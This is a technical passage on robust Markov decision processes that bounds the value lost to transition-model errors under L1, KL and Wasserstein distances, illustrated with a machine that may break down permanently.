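Exchanging the roles of the two kernels throughout the derivation gives a valid bound that uses the model's visits. The one-step error then uses the true value function v*, which is unknown but has a range of at most 1/(1 − γ). The resulting bound is the same as the one above, with the model's visits w_P in place of w. It bounds the loss at 9.9 for the missing breakdown and 9.8 for the imaginary mechanic, both close to the actual losses.

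So the planner doesn't need to know the true visits, but still needs an upper limit on the error in each state and can't get that from the model. The planner with the imaginary mechanic gets the useful figure of 9.8 only by accepting that everything in the model about Broken might be wrong.

### Safe policies from an error function

An error function e(s,a) bounds the model's L1 error for each state and action. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* uses one to help a company replace its current policy, the baseline, with a safe policy, meaning one that earns at least as much as the baseline in the true environment.

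The simplest method in that paper subtracts a penalty proportional to e(s,a) from every reward and then solves the model as an ordinary MDP. With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of γe(s,a)/(2(1 − γ)) is enough. Penalties accumulate at the rate at which the policy visits the doubtful states in the model, so by the exchanged form of the bound, the policy's penalized value is never above its true value. The company adopts the new policy if this penalized value beats the baseline. A robust policy over the set that e defines has a worst-case value at least as high, so it passes the same test at least as often. In the machine example, if the planner sets e to 2 for Broken and 0 elsewhere, Fast has a penalized value of 90.1. Its robust value is 91.0, because the worst model in the set makes the breakdown permanent.

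The safety theorem assumes that the true error never exceeds e(s,a), or in other words that P* is in the set. If it does exceed e in some places, the identity gives what remains. Let x(s) be the excess in state s under the robust policy's action, meaning the distance from the true next-state distribution to the nearest one that the set allows. Comparing P* with the kernel made up of those nearest distributions gives

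V(π_U, P*) ≥ V_U − γ/(2(1 − γ)) · Σ w(s) x(s)

A policy that passed the test with a margin therefore stays safe as long as the weighted excess is smaller than that margin. The operator in the earlier example assumes q is at most 0.003 when it is really 0.01, and therefore runs the machine Slow. The uniform bound guarantees only 39.1, but the whole excess belongs to Fast, so the weighted bound guarantees the full 80.

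Regret also depends on model errors along the best policy's path, since those errors may have led the planner to reject that policy. Here Slow is both the chosen policy and the best one, and the model has no error about Slow, so the weighted bound on regret is zero, compared with 91 for the uniform bound.

The acceptance test can be too strict when the new policy and the baseline share uncertainty. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) consider a case where the baseline's performance is uncertain, so the test has to compare the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. In their example, an uncertain state yields anything from −10 to 10 under both policies, and the new policy earns 1 more elsewhere. The new policy's worst case is −9 and the baseline's best case is 10, so the test rejects a policy that is better by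 1 under every kernel in the set. They propose instead to maximise the new policy's worst-case improvement over the baseline, evaluating both under the same kernel.

This problem is NP-hard, and its solution may have to be a randomised policy. Petrik and colleagues approximate it by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes, which turns the problem into an ordinary robust MDP. It also puts the true model outside the ambiguity set whenever the estimates for those actions are wrong. They defend the approximation by arguing that the data often come from running the baseline, and that errors in the baseline's transitions tend to affect both policies alike.

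In the first experiment, a grid model of customers using a website, the data came from random actions, so the first defence didn't apply. The approximation still improved on the baseline with few samples, while the policy that was optimal in the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. The second experiment modelled buying and selling stored energy. The battery physics was known, so only the transitions between ten price levels were uncertain, and high prices were rarer in the data than low ones. The approximation did best in most cases there too, though over only five runs. Both experiments varied the amount of data, but neither placed the true model at a measured distance outside the set.

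### Choosing where the error falls

When no available model fits the environment exactly, some error remains, and how the planner fits the model determines where. Fitting by likelihood favours accuracy where data are plentiful. Dann and colleagues instead fit a simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy whose value the simulator estimates least accurately.

To find such a policy, they define a second decision problem that keeps the true environment's transitions but uses the simulator's one-step error as the reward at each step. They measure that error by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability has to move and how far. The best policy in this problem visits the places where errors accumulate. That policy's value, times a constant that reflects how sharply values change between nearby states, bounds the simulator's error for every policy under consideration.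 The algorithm collects new data where the error is high, refits the simulator and repeats.

On five simulated control tasks, this reduced the prediction error in regions with abrupt dynamics, such as ground contact and joint limits, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with likelihood fitting on the original data. On the pendulum task, the more useful simulator had a higher average error over all states (0.076 versus 0.055) but a lower error in the sensitive regions (0.081 versus 0.178).

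In a further test on four tasks, policies trained only in the new simulators came close to the best real return on every task. Policies trained in simulators fitted by likelihood to data from a reward-seeking policy failed on three. The two methods differed in both the data and the fitting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The method requires access to the real environment and deliberately samples the parts where the model is worst. For the mechanic, that means breaking a machine. Without such visits, Dann and colleagues can still bound the error from existing data if there is a finite coverage constant, which limits how many times more often a policy visits any state and action than they appear in the data. Records of a machine that has never broken contain no visits to Broken, so no finite constant exists for Fast. The planner then has to let a machine break, get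 the information elsewhere, or change the model to treat unknown states as traps.

### Errors about actions that the policy never takes

An error about an untried action can't reduce the current policy's value, but it can hide a better policy. Suppose the operator runs the machine Slow because q is 0.01, and then a new bearing lowers q to 0.0004. Fast would now earn 96, so Slow's regret is 16. The machine's records will look the same as before for as long as it runs Slow.

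Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* for operators who keep recalibrating a simulator from the results of their own policy. If the simulator estimates each state and action separately, it keeps its old estimate for anything the policy never tries. They construct a case in which the reward for an untried action rises by D in each period. If that action becomes the better one at period T₀, the regret over T undiscounted periods is at least D((T + 1 − T₀)/2)² − D/4, however often the operator recalibrates.

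Finding out requires trying the other action, which incurs a loss if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that if each trial in that case loses at least p, any test with false-alarm rate α and miss rate β has an expected loss of at least p(1 − α − β). In the machine example, taking one Fast step and then returning to Slow loses about 0.6 if q is still 0.01. The operator would need many such steps, because a single one gives almost no information about a probability this small.

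Their simulations covered 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at many machines without showing in the policy's own records, limited experiments on some machines earned a median of 72 percent more than leaving the original policy alone. Recalibration without experiments earned 51 percent more. It did this well because it fitted one shared pattern of demand, so it could use sales at the usual stock levels to make estimates for untried levels.

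When nothing had changed, the limited experiments usually lost about 2 percent of the original policy's value. Of two standard exploration methods, which could try other actions on any machine at any time, the first lost 16 to 30 percent and the second 87 to 96 percent. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, where mistakes were expensive and only a few machines had changed, the first method went bankrupt in 86 percent of runs, compared with 12 percent for the limited experiments and 7 percent for recalibration alone.

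## How robust values change with the set and the choice of distance

Each time an operator recalibrates, the ambiguity set changes, and the robust value changes with it. A small change in the set produces a small change in the value, and a short proof gives the rate. But whether a change is small depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions, and the common measures give very different results for rare breakdowns.

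### Moving the set

For two rectangular sets U and U', the Hausdorff distance between U(s,a) and U'(s,a) is the largest distance from a member of either one to the nearest member of the other. H is the maximum of this distance over all states and actions, measured in L1. If the operator raises the limit on q from 0.0005 to 0.001, every old kernel stays in the set and the farthest new one has q = 0.001, so H = 2 × 0.0005 = 0.001.

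Write T and T' for one robust Bellman update with each set, and apply both to the same value function v, whose values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Whatever distribution nature picks from U'(s,a), there is one in U(s,a) within H of it. The expected next values under these two distributions differ by at most H/2 times the range of v. Nature can therefore do almost as much damage with U as with U', and vice versa. Choosing the best action afterwards cannot widen the gap, which gives

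|Tv(s) − T'v(s)| ≤ γH / (2(1 − γ))

The robust value functions v_U and v_U' are the fixed points of the two updates. Let e be the largest difference between them. Going from Tv_U to T'v_U changes the result by at most the amount above. Going from T'v_U to T'v_U' changes it by at most γe, because an update multiplies differences by at most γ. So e ≤ γH/(2(1 − γ)) + γe, and therefore

|V_U − V_U'| ≤ γH / (2(1 − γ)²)

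The robust value is thus a Lipschitz function of the set, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the set. The multiple is the one in the classical simulation lemma, and the overlap argument tightens the bound in the same way. Any policy's values under its worst kernel in U and the nearest kernel in U' differ by at most Loss(H). Its worst-case values over the two sets therefore differ by at most Loss(H), and so do the robust values, which are the highest worst-case values any policy achieves. When the operator raises the limit from 0.0005 to 0.001, the robust value falls by 4.3, from 95.3 to 91.0. The linear bound on this drop is 4.95, and Loss(H) is 4.72.

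Many risk measures equal the worst expected cost over a set of reweighted distributions, so a risk-averse planner who uses one is in effect solving a robust problem. Shao, Gupta and Haskell (2022), in *Robustness to Modeling Errors in Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Problems*, give conditions under which the optimal value is Lipschitz in a parameter that can change the risk measure, the transition kernel and the costs together.

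### Replanning and not replanning

These bounds compare the best value for one set with the best value for another, and the planner may use a different policy for each. Suppose the operator raises the limit on q from 0.001 to 0.01. The robust value falls by only 11, from 91.0 to 80, because the operator switches to Slow. If the operator keeps running the machine Fast, the worst-case value falls by about 41, to 50.3 at q = 0.01.

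The operator's true value can jump even where the robust value is continuous. The robust policy switches to Slow at a limit of about 0.0025. At that point, the true value rises from 50.3 to 80 if q is really 0.01, and falls from 100 to 80 if q is really 0. An arbitrarily small change in the set is enough to cause either jump.

If the planner adds the true next-state distributions to a rectangular set, the set moves by a Hausdorff distance of exactly d, the distance from the truth to the original set. The robust value then falls by at most Loss(d), and the new robust policy earns at least the new robust value under the true model. By the central bound, the old policy also earns at least V_U − Loss(d), so this guarantee holds even if the planner never learns of the error.

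Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, study how very small changes to the transition kernel P affect the optimal value. Their motivating example is transport logistics, where modellers often ignore unlikely events for lack of data. They replace P with (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q might send a lorry to a state that P rules out, and compute the derivative of the optimal value at ε = 0. A large derivative suggests that the event is worth modelling. They separately compute the derivative of the value when the planner keeps the old policy.

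If the old policy is the only optimal one, the two derivatives agree, because a small enough change leaves that policy optimal. For the machine at q = 0, both are −9,900 per unit of q, which is the classical constant of 4,950 per unit of L1 distance. They don't show how the two cases diverge as q grows. Extrapolating from the derivative gives a loss of 99 at q = 0.01, but the operator who replans loses 20 and the one who keeps running the machine Fast loses 49.7.

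### What L1 and KL charge for a new transition

The L1 distance is 2q whether the model leaves out a transition of probability q or assigns that probability to the wrong one of two nearly identical states.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model is

KL(P*‖P̂) = Σ P*(s') log( P*(s') / P̂(s') )

If P̂ gives a state probability zero and P* does not, the fraction is infinite, and so is the sum, however small the true probability is. KL balls of this kind therefore contain only models within the nominal model's support, and none of them contains P* in this case. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, point out the extreme case: when the nominal kernel is deterministic, the ball contains only that kernel. This happens if an operator's log shows no breakdowns and the operator sets the nominal q to 0, so the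 robust value of Fast is 100 at any radius. The chi-squared distance, which averages the squared relative error, has the same problem.

The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters. If the model P̂ omits a breakdown that has probability q under the truth P*, then KL(P̂‖P*) is log(1/(1 − q)), or about q when q is small. A ball of radius ρ defined with this order therefore allows q up to 1 − e^(−ρ).

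If the nominal model gives the breakdown any positive probability, the usual KL divergence is finite and often small. When the true q is 0.01, the divergence is 0.014 for a nominal q of 0.001 and only 0.082 for a nominal q of one in a million, because KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio. Raising the nominal q from zero to one in a million therefore reduces the divergence from infinity to 0.082, while raising it from there to the true value removes only the remaining 0.082.

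To turn a KL divergence into a bound on lost value, one can use Pinsker's inequality:

‖P* − P̂‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(P*‖P̂))

Substituting this into the classical simulation lemma bounds the loss by γ√(2 KL)/(2(1 − γ)²). The bound grows as the square root of the divergence, so halving it requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. At γ = 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.0000005 allows a loss of up to 4.95.

The square-root bound from Pinsker's inequality is accurate for evenly balanced outcomes but much too pessimistic for rare events. Between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 percent of the time, it gives an L1 distance of 0.02, which is correct to several digits. When the true q is 0.01 and the model's is 0.001, it allows an L1 distance of 0.168, for which the tight loss bound is 89. The actual distance is 0.018, for which the bound is 47. A planner who knows the divergence but not the distributions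 must use the larger bound.

### When neighbouring states have similar values

The Wasserstein distance, unlike L1 and KL, depends on how far apart the states are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a value function v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance between states, its expected values under two distributions differ by at most L_v times the Wasserstein distance between them.

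So the bound needs L_v, and one can derive it from the model. Suppose that the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance between states. Suppose also that, for the same action, next-state distributions from two states a distance x apart have a Wasserstein distance of at most L_P·x. If v changes by at most L_v per unit, then after one Bellman update it changes by at most L_r + γL_P·L_v per unit. Repeating the update keeps this number bounded only if γL_P < 1, and it then settles at

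L_v = L_r / (1 − γL_P)

The condition has a simple meaning. Two copies of the system that start close together may drift apart by a factor of L_P at each step, and discounting has to outpace the drift. When it does, the recursion behind the simulation lemma shows that the optimal values of two kernels at most W apart differ by at most

γ L_r W / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P))

With γ = 0.99 and L_r = 1, the bound is about 196W if the distance between neighbouring copies of the system halves at each step, and 9,900W if it stays the same. The first figure is smaller because stability reduces one of the two horizon factors from 100 to about 2.

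The formula is exact for the two-state machine. If Working and Broken are one unit apart and the machine runs Fast, then L_r = 1, the kernel with breakdown probability q has L_P = 1 − q, and a model that omits the breakdown has error W = q. The formula gives Loss(2q), the tight bound, which the machine attains. With only two states, however, the formula cannot benefit from some states being closer together than others.

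The condition γL_P < 1 can fail even in very simple systems. In an example from Wang and Blanchet, the state is a number x between 0 and 1 that doubles at each step until it reaches 1. There is one action, nothing is random, and the reward is Lipschitz. For γ = 0.707, γL_P is 1.41 and the value function is √x, which is infinitely steep at 0. Moving the state from 0 to 0.0001 changes the value by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

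A jump in the reward is worse, because a small error in Wasserstein distance can then cause a large error in value. Suppose that a gauge shows the machine's wear on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the machine seizes for good at 1. Slow adds no wear, so it is worth 80 at every level below 1 and nothing at 1. The reward jumps at 1, so L_r is not finite. Suppose the operator takes one Fast step, which moves the gauge to a new level, and then runs the machine Slow. If the true new level is 1, a model that puts it at 0.999 has a Wasserstein error of 0.001 and overstates the value by 79.

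The table compares this error with others. The last column shows how much the model overstates the value of the operator's policy. Working and Broken are again one unit apart.

| Model's error | L1 | KL, truth to model | Wasserstein | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q is 0 instead of 0.01 | 0.02 | infinite | 0.01 | 49.7 |
| q is 0.001 instead of 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 40.7 |
| Wear is 0.500 instead of 0.501 | 2 | infinite | 0.001 | 0 |
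| Wear is 0.999 instead of 1 | 2 | infinite | 0.001 | 79 |

The L1 and KL distances are large for the harmless gauge error, and the Wasserstein distance is small for the disastrous error. No single column ranks the four errors by the damage they do.

### Robustness as smoothing

Wang and Blanchet prove that robustness itself repairs some of the steepness. If nature may choose any next-state distribution within a Wasserstein radius δ > 0 of the nominal one, the robust value function is Lipschitz even when γL_P exceeds 1. For rewards between 0 and 1 and the ordinary Wasserstein distance, their argument gives a constant of

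L_r + L_P / ((1 − γ)δ)

The proof uses duality, but a simple mixing argument shows why the result is true. The nominal distributions at two neighbouring states are some small distance ρ apart, so any distribution within δ of one is within δ + ρ of the other. Take any distribution within δ + ρ of a nominal distribution, and mix the two with weight δ/(δ + ρ) on the more distant distribution and the rest on the nominal one. The mixture is within δ of the nominal distribution, so it was already allowed at the smaller radius. Widening the radius from δ to δ + ρ therefore lowers the worst-case expected value by at most a fraction ρ/(δ + ρ) of the nominal expected value.

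KL balls do not smooth the value function in this way. In the doubling example, a KL ball contains only the nominal kernel, so the value function remains √x.

This bears directly on a truth outside the set. Let d_W be the largest Wasserstein distance, over states and actions, from the true next-state distribution to the set, and let L_U be the Lipschitz constant of the robust value function v_U. At each step, v_U is at most the reward plus γ times the average of v_U under any distribution in the set, including the one nearest the truth. Replacing that distribution by the true one costs at most γL_U·d_W, and summing over the horizon gives

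V(π_U, P*) ≥ V_U − γL_U·d_W / (1 − γ)

The theorem does not require the policy's true value function to be smooth. This matters because a policy that switches abruptly between actions can make that function jump. But the bound is weak with the general constant above. At γ = 0.99 and L_P = 1, it guarantees nothing unless d_W is below about 1 percent of the radius δ. A planner can get a tighter bound by solving the robust problem and measuring the steepness of v_U directly. The theorem also assumes that the rewards and the nominal kernel are Lipschitz, so it does not apply to the machine that seizes at 1.

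### Bounds that are linear in the Wasserstein radius

How much lower is the robust value than the best value attainable in the true model? Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the difference between the values of robust and non-robust Markov decision*, answer this for a Wasserstein ball of radius ε. They assume that the true kernel lies in the ball, that its Lipschitz constant L_P is below 1/γ, and that the reward, which may depend on the next state, is Lipschitz with constant L_r. Their bound contains a double sum that simplifies to

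0 ≤ V_true − V_U ≤ 2 L_r ε (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P))

The number of state dimensions does not appear in the bound. The factor 2 drops out if the true kernel is the centre of the ball, because the bound uses the Hausdorff distance between the ball and the set containing only the true kernel. This is the distance from the true kernel to the farthest kernel in the ball, which is at most ε from the centre and at most 2ε from any other point inside. If the true kernel lies d_W outside the ball, the same reasoning gives 2ε + d_W in place of 2ε, though the true optimum may then be lower than the robust value.

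Neufeld and Sester illustrate the bound with a betting game. An agent repeatedly tosses ten fair coins and may bet one dollar on whether the next toss will show more or fewer heads than the last. The next toss doesn't depend on the current one, so L_P = 0, and with γ = 0.45 the bound is 2.6ε. After a toss with five heads, the game is worth about 0.38 to an agent who knows that the coins are fair, and never betting is worth 0. So the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.15 heads, even though the small γ and zero L_P keep the bound low.

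Gim, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control*, treat systems that move continuously under a random disturbance, and let both the radius and the centre of the ball change. They show that two Wasserstein balls with radii θ and θ' are at most |θ − θ'| plus the distance between their centres apart in Hausdorff distance. The optimal robust cost then changes by at most

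L_w L_c / (r(r − L_F))

times that sum. Here r is the discount rate, L_w measures how strongly the disturbance affects the motion, and L_c how steeply the cost varies with the state. L_F limits how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. The bound requires r > L_F, which is the continuous-time version of γL_P < 1, since distances grow at most like e^(L_F·t) while discounting shrinks costs like e^(−rt).

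One of Gim and colleagues' examples has a closed form. A controller steers a point along a line at a speed of up to 1, and the cost rises with the distance from the origin. Ambiguity of radius θ is exactly equivalent to cutting the top speed to 1 − θ. With r = 1, the bound on the rise in cost is 0.65θ. For a point that starts one unit from the origin, the formula gives a cost of 0.16 without ambiguity and 0.50 at θ = 1, where nature cancels the controls entirely. The actual rise is about half the bound. Gim and colleagues note that they have not shown that the constant is the best possible.

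### Convergence without a rate

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, show that dropping Lipschitz conditions changes little when distance is measured in L1. For per-stage costs between 0 and 1 and kernels at most d apart, they prove that optimal costs differ by at most γd/(1 − γ)². The cost of a policy that is optimal for the wrong model exceeds the true optimum by at most 2γd/(1 − γ)². These constants are twice as large as those from the classical simulation lemma, but the result also holds when the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state.

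However, L1 distance is often too strict to be useful. If a deterministic simulator predicts a next state even slightly different from the true one, the L1 distance is 2, the maximum. An empirical distribution built from samples of a continuous quantity also stays at distance 2 from the true distribution, however many samples there are. Both still converge weakly as the simulator's error shrinks and the number of samples grows, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges. On bounded spaces like those in the examples below, weak convergence is equivalent to convergence in Wasserstein distance.

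Weak convergence of the kernels doesn't by itself make the optimal costs converge. In one of Kara and Yüksel's counterexamples, the state lies between −1 and 1, the controller guesses either −1 or 1 at each step, and the cost is the squared error of the guess. Under the first kernel, the state jumps at random between the two endpoints, so every guess can be right and the optimal cost is zero. Under the second, the state lands a distance 1/n short of an endpoint, and from any interior point it moves to 0 and stays there. Every guess is then off by 1 from the second step on, for a total cost of about 98 when γ = 0.99. The kernels get arbitrarily close as n grows, but a planner who uses the wrong one still misjudges the optimal cost by about 98, whichever kernel is true.

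Another counterexample shows that a policy optimal for the model can perform badly in the true system even when the two optimal costs are equal. In the true system, every action sends the state to the point 1, where one action costs 3 and the others cost nothing. In the model, a system that starts at 0 can jump back and forth around 1 without ever coming closer than 1/n. A policy that is optimal for the model from that start can therefore take any action near 1, including the one that costs 3. The optimal cost is zero in both systems, but a policy that takes this action incurs a cost of 3 at every step after the first in the true system.

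The fix is to require a policy that is optimal from every starting state, including states that are unreachable under the model. Kara and Yüksel prove that the cost of such a policy in the true system converges to the optimum. They assume that costs are bounded and continuous, the set of actions is compact, and the kernels are continuous and converge even when the state and action vary slightly along the way. Solving the Bellman equation in every state produces such a policy, but training only on simulated paths may not. The theorem gives no rate, so a planner cannot use it to calculate how much a given error raises the cost.

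The last of these assumptions, which rules out models that converge for each action separately but not for all actions together, matters even in L1. In another of their examples, the next state is uniform on an interval of length 1 that starts at uⁿ, where the action u is between 0 and 1. For each fixed u below 1, the starting point goes to 0 as n grows, as it should. But the planner can pick u = e^(−1/n), which makes uⁿ equal to 1/e for every n. The model then predicts a cost of 1.10 per step, while the true cost is 1.42. The distance d reflects this failure because it takes the largest error over all actions, and that error does not shrink as n grows.

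### A robust policy from the wrong source of data

Suppose that the samples come from a proxy. In Ramani's setting, the next state is a known function of the state, the action and a random disturbance. The disturbance has distribution μ on the test bench and μ_true in the factory. The planner draws N samples from μ, builds an ambiguity set of radius ε around them, and runs the resulting robust policy in the factory. Theorem 7 of the paper bounds the regret there by

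regret ≤ (2ψ(ε) + β(μ_true, μ)) · Δ / (1 − γ)

The function ψ converts the radius into a common unit. It is ε for Wasserstein balls, 2ε for total variation and √(2ε) for KL, where the square root again comes from Pinsker's inequality. The unit is the bounded Lipschitz metric β, the largest difference in average that two distributions can show on any function whose maximum size and Lipschitz constant add up to at most 1. It never exceeds the L1 or the Wasserstein distance. Δ collects the constants of the problem:

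Δ = c_max/(1 − γ)² + L_c/(1 − γ) + γL_c L_F / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_F))

Here c_max is the largest cost per step, and L_c and L_F are the Lipschitz constants of the costs and the dynamics. The theorem again requires γL_F < 1. It holds with at least the probability that the set contains μ, so the confidence level applies only to the bench, not to the factory.

The radius term, 2ψ(ε), shrinks as data accumulate, but sometimes slowly. For a disturbance with m ≥ 3 dimensions, the Wasserstein radius that Ramani uses falls as N^(−1/m), where N is the number of samples. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^m times as many samples, or about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. The mismatch term, β(μ_true, μ), does not depend on N or ε because it compares two fixed distributions.

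The constants in Ramani's bound are large. For the machine that breaks with probability 0.0005 on the bench and 0.01 in the factory, β = 0.0063 and Δ/(1 − γ) is 2 million, so the mismatch term is about 12,700, even though no policy can lose more than 100. With γ close to 1, the bound grows as the cube of the effective horizon. For this machine, the L1 regret bound for a planner who trusts the bench estimate is far better, at 97, and the actual regret of running Fast is about 30. Ramani's theorem is more useful for disturbances on a continuous scale, where a small shift can put two distributions at the maximum L1 distance.

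Widening the ambiguity set to protect against a mismatch only loosens this regret bound, because a larger ε raises the radius term 2ψ(ε) and leaves β unchanged. This is true even if the set becomes wide enough to include μ_true. The radius must then be about as large as the mismatch, so the mismatch also enters the bound through 2ψ(ε). Including μ_true does restore the original guarantee, but that guarantee covers the policy's value, not its regret.

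No bound could avoid this without more information. Suppose one factory is as clean as the bench, with q = 0.0005, and another is dusty, with q = 0.01. The bench data are identical in both cases. With a narrow set, the operator runs the machine Fast, which is right in the clean factory but has a regret of 30 in the dusty one. With a wide set, the operator runs it Slow, which is right in the dusty factory but has a regret of 15 in the clean one. Changing the radius moves the regret from one factory to the other. Ramani cites a result for finite-horizon problems that no method can in general reduce the error below the distance between the proxy and the true distribution. In the same work, the error does fall below that distance, under extra assumptions about the transition probabilities, when the planner first explores the true system and then adjusts the policy.

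## When rare irreversible transitions cause gradual or sudden loss

A planner can explore the true system and adjust the policy afterwards only if exploring does no permanent damage. A small model error also causes the largest loss for its size when the model omits a permanent breakdown, because the loss then equals the tight bound. The omission can reduce the value by 1 percent or by 99 percent, depending on how long the machine runs, how soon someone repairs it and how much harm a breakdown does.

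### How long the machine runs

Suppose the operator runs the machine Fast for H steps and adds up the rewards without discounting. After t steps the machine is still working with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected total is

1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)^(H−1) = (1 − (1 − q)^H) / q

A model that omits the breakdown predicts a total of H. If q is really 0.0001, the model is only 0.0002 from the truth in L1 distance, in every row of this table:

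| Steps H | qH | Predicted total | Actual total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 952 | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 6,321 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |

When q is small, the operator gets about (1 − e^(−qH))/(qH) of the predicted total, a fraction that depends only on the product qH. If qH is also small, the lost fraction is about qH/2, because the machine breaks with probability about qH and a break loses half the run on average. If qH is large, the machine earns about 1/q in total, however long the run is.

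For any fixed H, the loss is a smooth function of q, but most of the increase happens within a range of q with width of order 1/H. Over 100 steps, the loss rises steadily to 37 percent as q goes from 0 to 0.01. Over a million steps, it reaches 37 percent at q = 0.000001. A planner who knows q to the nearest 0.0001 can therefore predict the loss over 100 steps to within half a percentage point, but may have almost no idea what it will be over a million.

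Discounting has much the same effect as ending the run early. With q = 0.0001, the omitted breakdown reduces the discounted value by 1 percent at γ = 0.99 and by 99 percent at γ = 0.999999.

A planner with a short horizon may therefore choose a trap even with a perfect model. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) gives an example much like the machine. One action gives a reward of 1 per step for T steps on average and then leads to a state with no reward, while the other gives 0.5 per step forever. A discounted planner with the correct model still picks the trap until its effective horizon is of order T. On the machine with q = 0.0001, Fast has a higher discounted value than Slow until the effective horizon passes about 2,500 steps. The robust guarantee holds throughout, but it covers only discounted value, and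 at γ = 0.99 rewards after step 1,000 carry less than 0.01 percent of the weight.

### The jump in the long-run average

When there is no natural discount factor, a planner may instead maximise the long-run average reward, the limit of the H-step total divided by H. Fast averages 1 if q = 0, but 0 for any positive q, because its total then never exceeds 1/q. The value jumps at q = 0, so no bound that shrinks to zero with the distance can hold there.

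Under the average-reward criterion, if every kernel in U has q = 0, the planner expects an average of 1 but gets 0 if the true q is positive, however small. If U contains even one kernel with a positive q, Fast has a worst-case average of 0, so the planner runs the machine Slow and earns 0.8 whatever the true q is. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the upper limit on q had to pass about 0.0025 before the robust policy switched to Slow.

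The jump can also mean that no worst-case kernel exists. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, give an example with a starting state that has reward 0 and two absorbing states, one with reward −1 per step and the other with reward 0. Nature chooses the probability α of leaving the start and the probability β of moving to the bad state, subject to β ≤ α(1 − α). If α is positive, the system eventually leaves the start and ends up in the bad state with probability β/α, which can be as high as 1 − α. The lowest possible average reward therefore approaches −1 as α shrinks to 0. But at α = 0 the system never leaves the start, and the average is 0. No kernel attains the worst-case average of −1, and the kernels that come close to it are also close to the kernel with α = 0, which causes no loss.

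With discounting, a worst kernel does exist, because leaving too slowly delays the harm until it is heavily discounted. By Grand-Clément and colleagues' formula, the worst α is about 0.09 for γ = 0.99 and about 0.01 for γ = 0.9999. A planner who takes the limit of these worst kernels as γ approaches 1 gets α = 0, the harmless kernel.

Such a jump can also happen without a rare event. *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel, 2020) gives an example in which the state is a point on a line and the cost per step is its distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1. Under one kernel the point stays at 0 forever. Under the other it moves 1/n to the right at every step and, like the broken machine, never returns. The kernels differ by only 1/n in Wasserstein distance, but the average cost is 0 under the first and 1 under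 the second, for every n. With γ = 0.99 and n = 10,000, however, the drift adds only 0.99 to the discounted cost, out of a possible 100.

### How soon someone repairs it

Now let a mechanic repair the broken machine with probability ρ per step, so that a repair takes 1/ρ steps on average. In the long run, breakdowns and repairs must balance. If the machine is working for a fraction w of the time, then wq = (1 − w)ρ, and the average reward of Fast is

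w = ρ / (q + ρ)

The loss from omitting the breakdown is now q/(q + ρ), which rises continuously from zero instead of jumping. Its initial slope is 1/ρ, the expected repair time. As ρ approaches zero, the breakdown becomes irreversible, and both the expected repair time and the initial slope become infinite.

With discounting, solving the value equations for the two states gives a fraction lost of y/(1 + y), where

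y = γq / (1 − γ + γρ)

The factor 1/(1 − γ + γρ) is the expected discounted time out of service after a breakdown. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps without repairs and about 9 steps if a repair takes 10 on average. For q = 0.0001 the losses are:

| Expected repair time | Loss at γ = 0.99 | Loss in long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 1.0% | 50% |
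| 1,000,000 steps | 1.0% | 99% |
| Never | 1.0% | 100% |

A repair that takes 1,000 steps and one that never happens give almost the same discounted return, but the first loses a tenth of the average reward and the second loses all of it.

The repair probability can be wrong too. If the planner has q right at 0.0001 but assumes ρ = 0.01 when nobody ever repairs the machine, the model predicts an average of 0.99 and the operator gets 0, although the distance between the model and the truth is 0.02. When q and ρ are both tiny, the average can be anything between 0 and 1, because it depends only on their ratio.

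Data may not reveal how sensitive the long-run average reward is. The general measure of this sensitivity is the span of the bias function, which is the largest difference in bias between states. A state's bias is the total extra reward from starting there, compared with earning the long-run average at every step. For the repairable machine, the span is 1/(q + ρ). Zurek and Chen prove that for any sample size n and any T, there are two problems with four states and one action, one with a span of 1 and the other with a span of T, such that n samples from each state are not enough to distinguish them with probability 3/4. So without further assumptions, no sample size fixed in advance is enough to give a reliable upper bound on the span.

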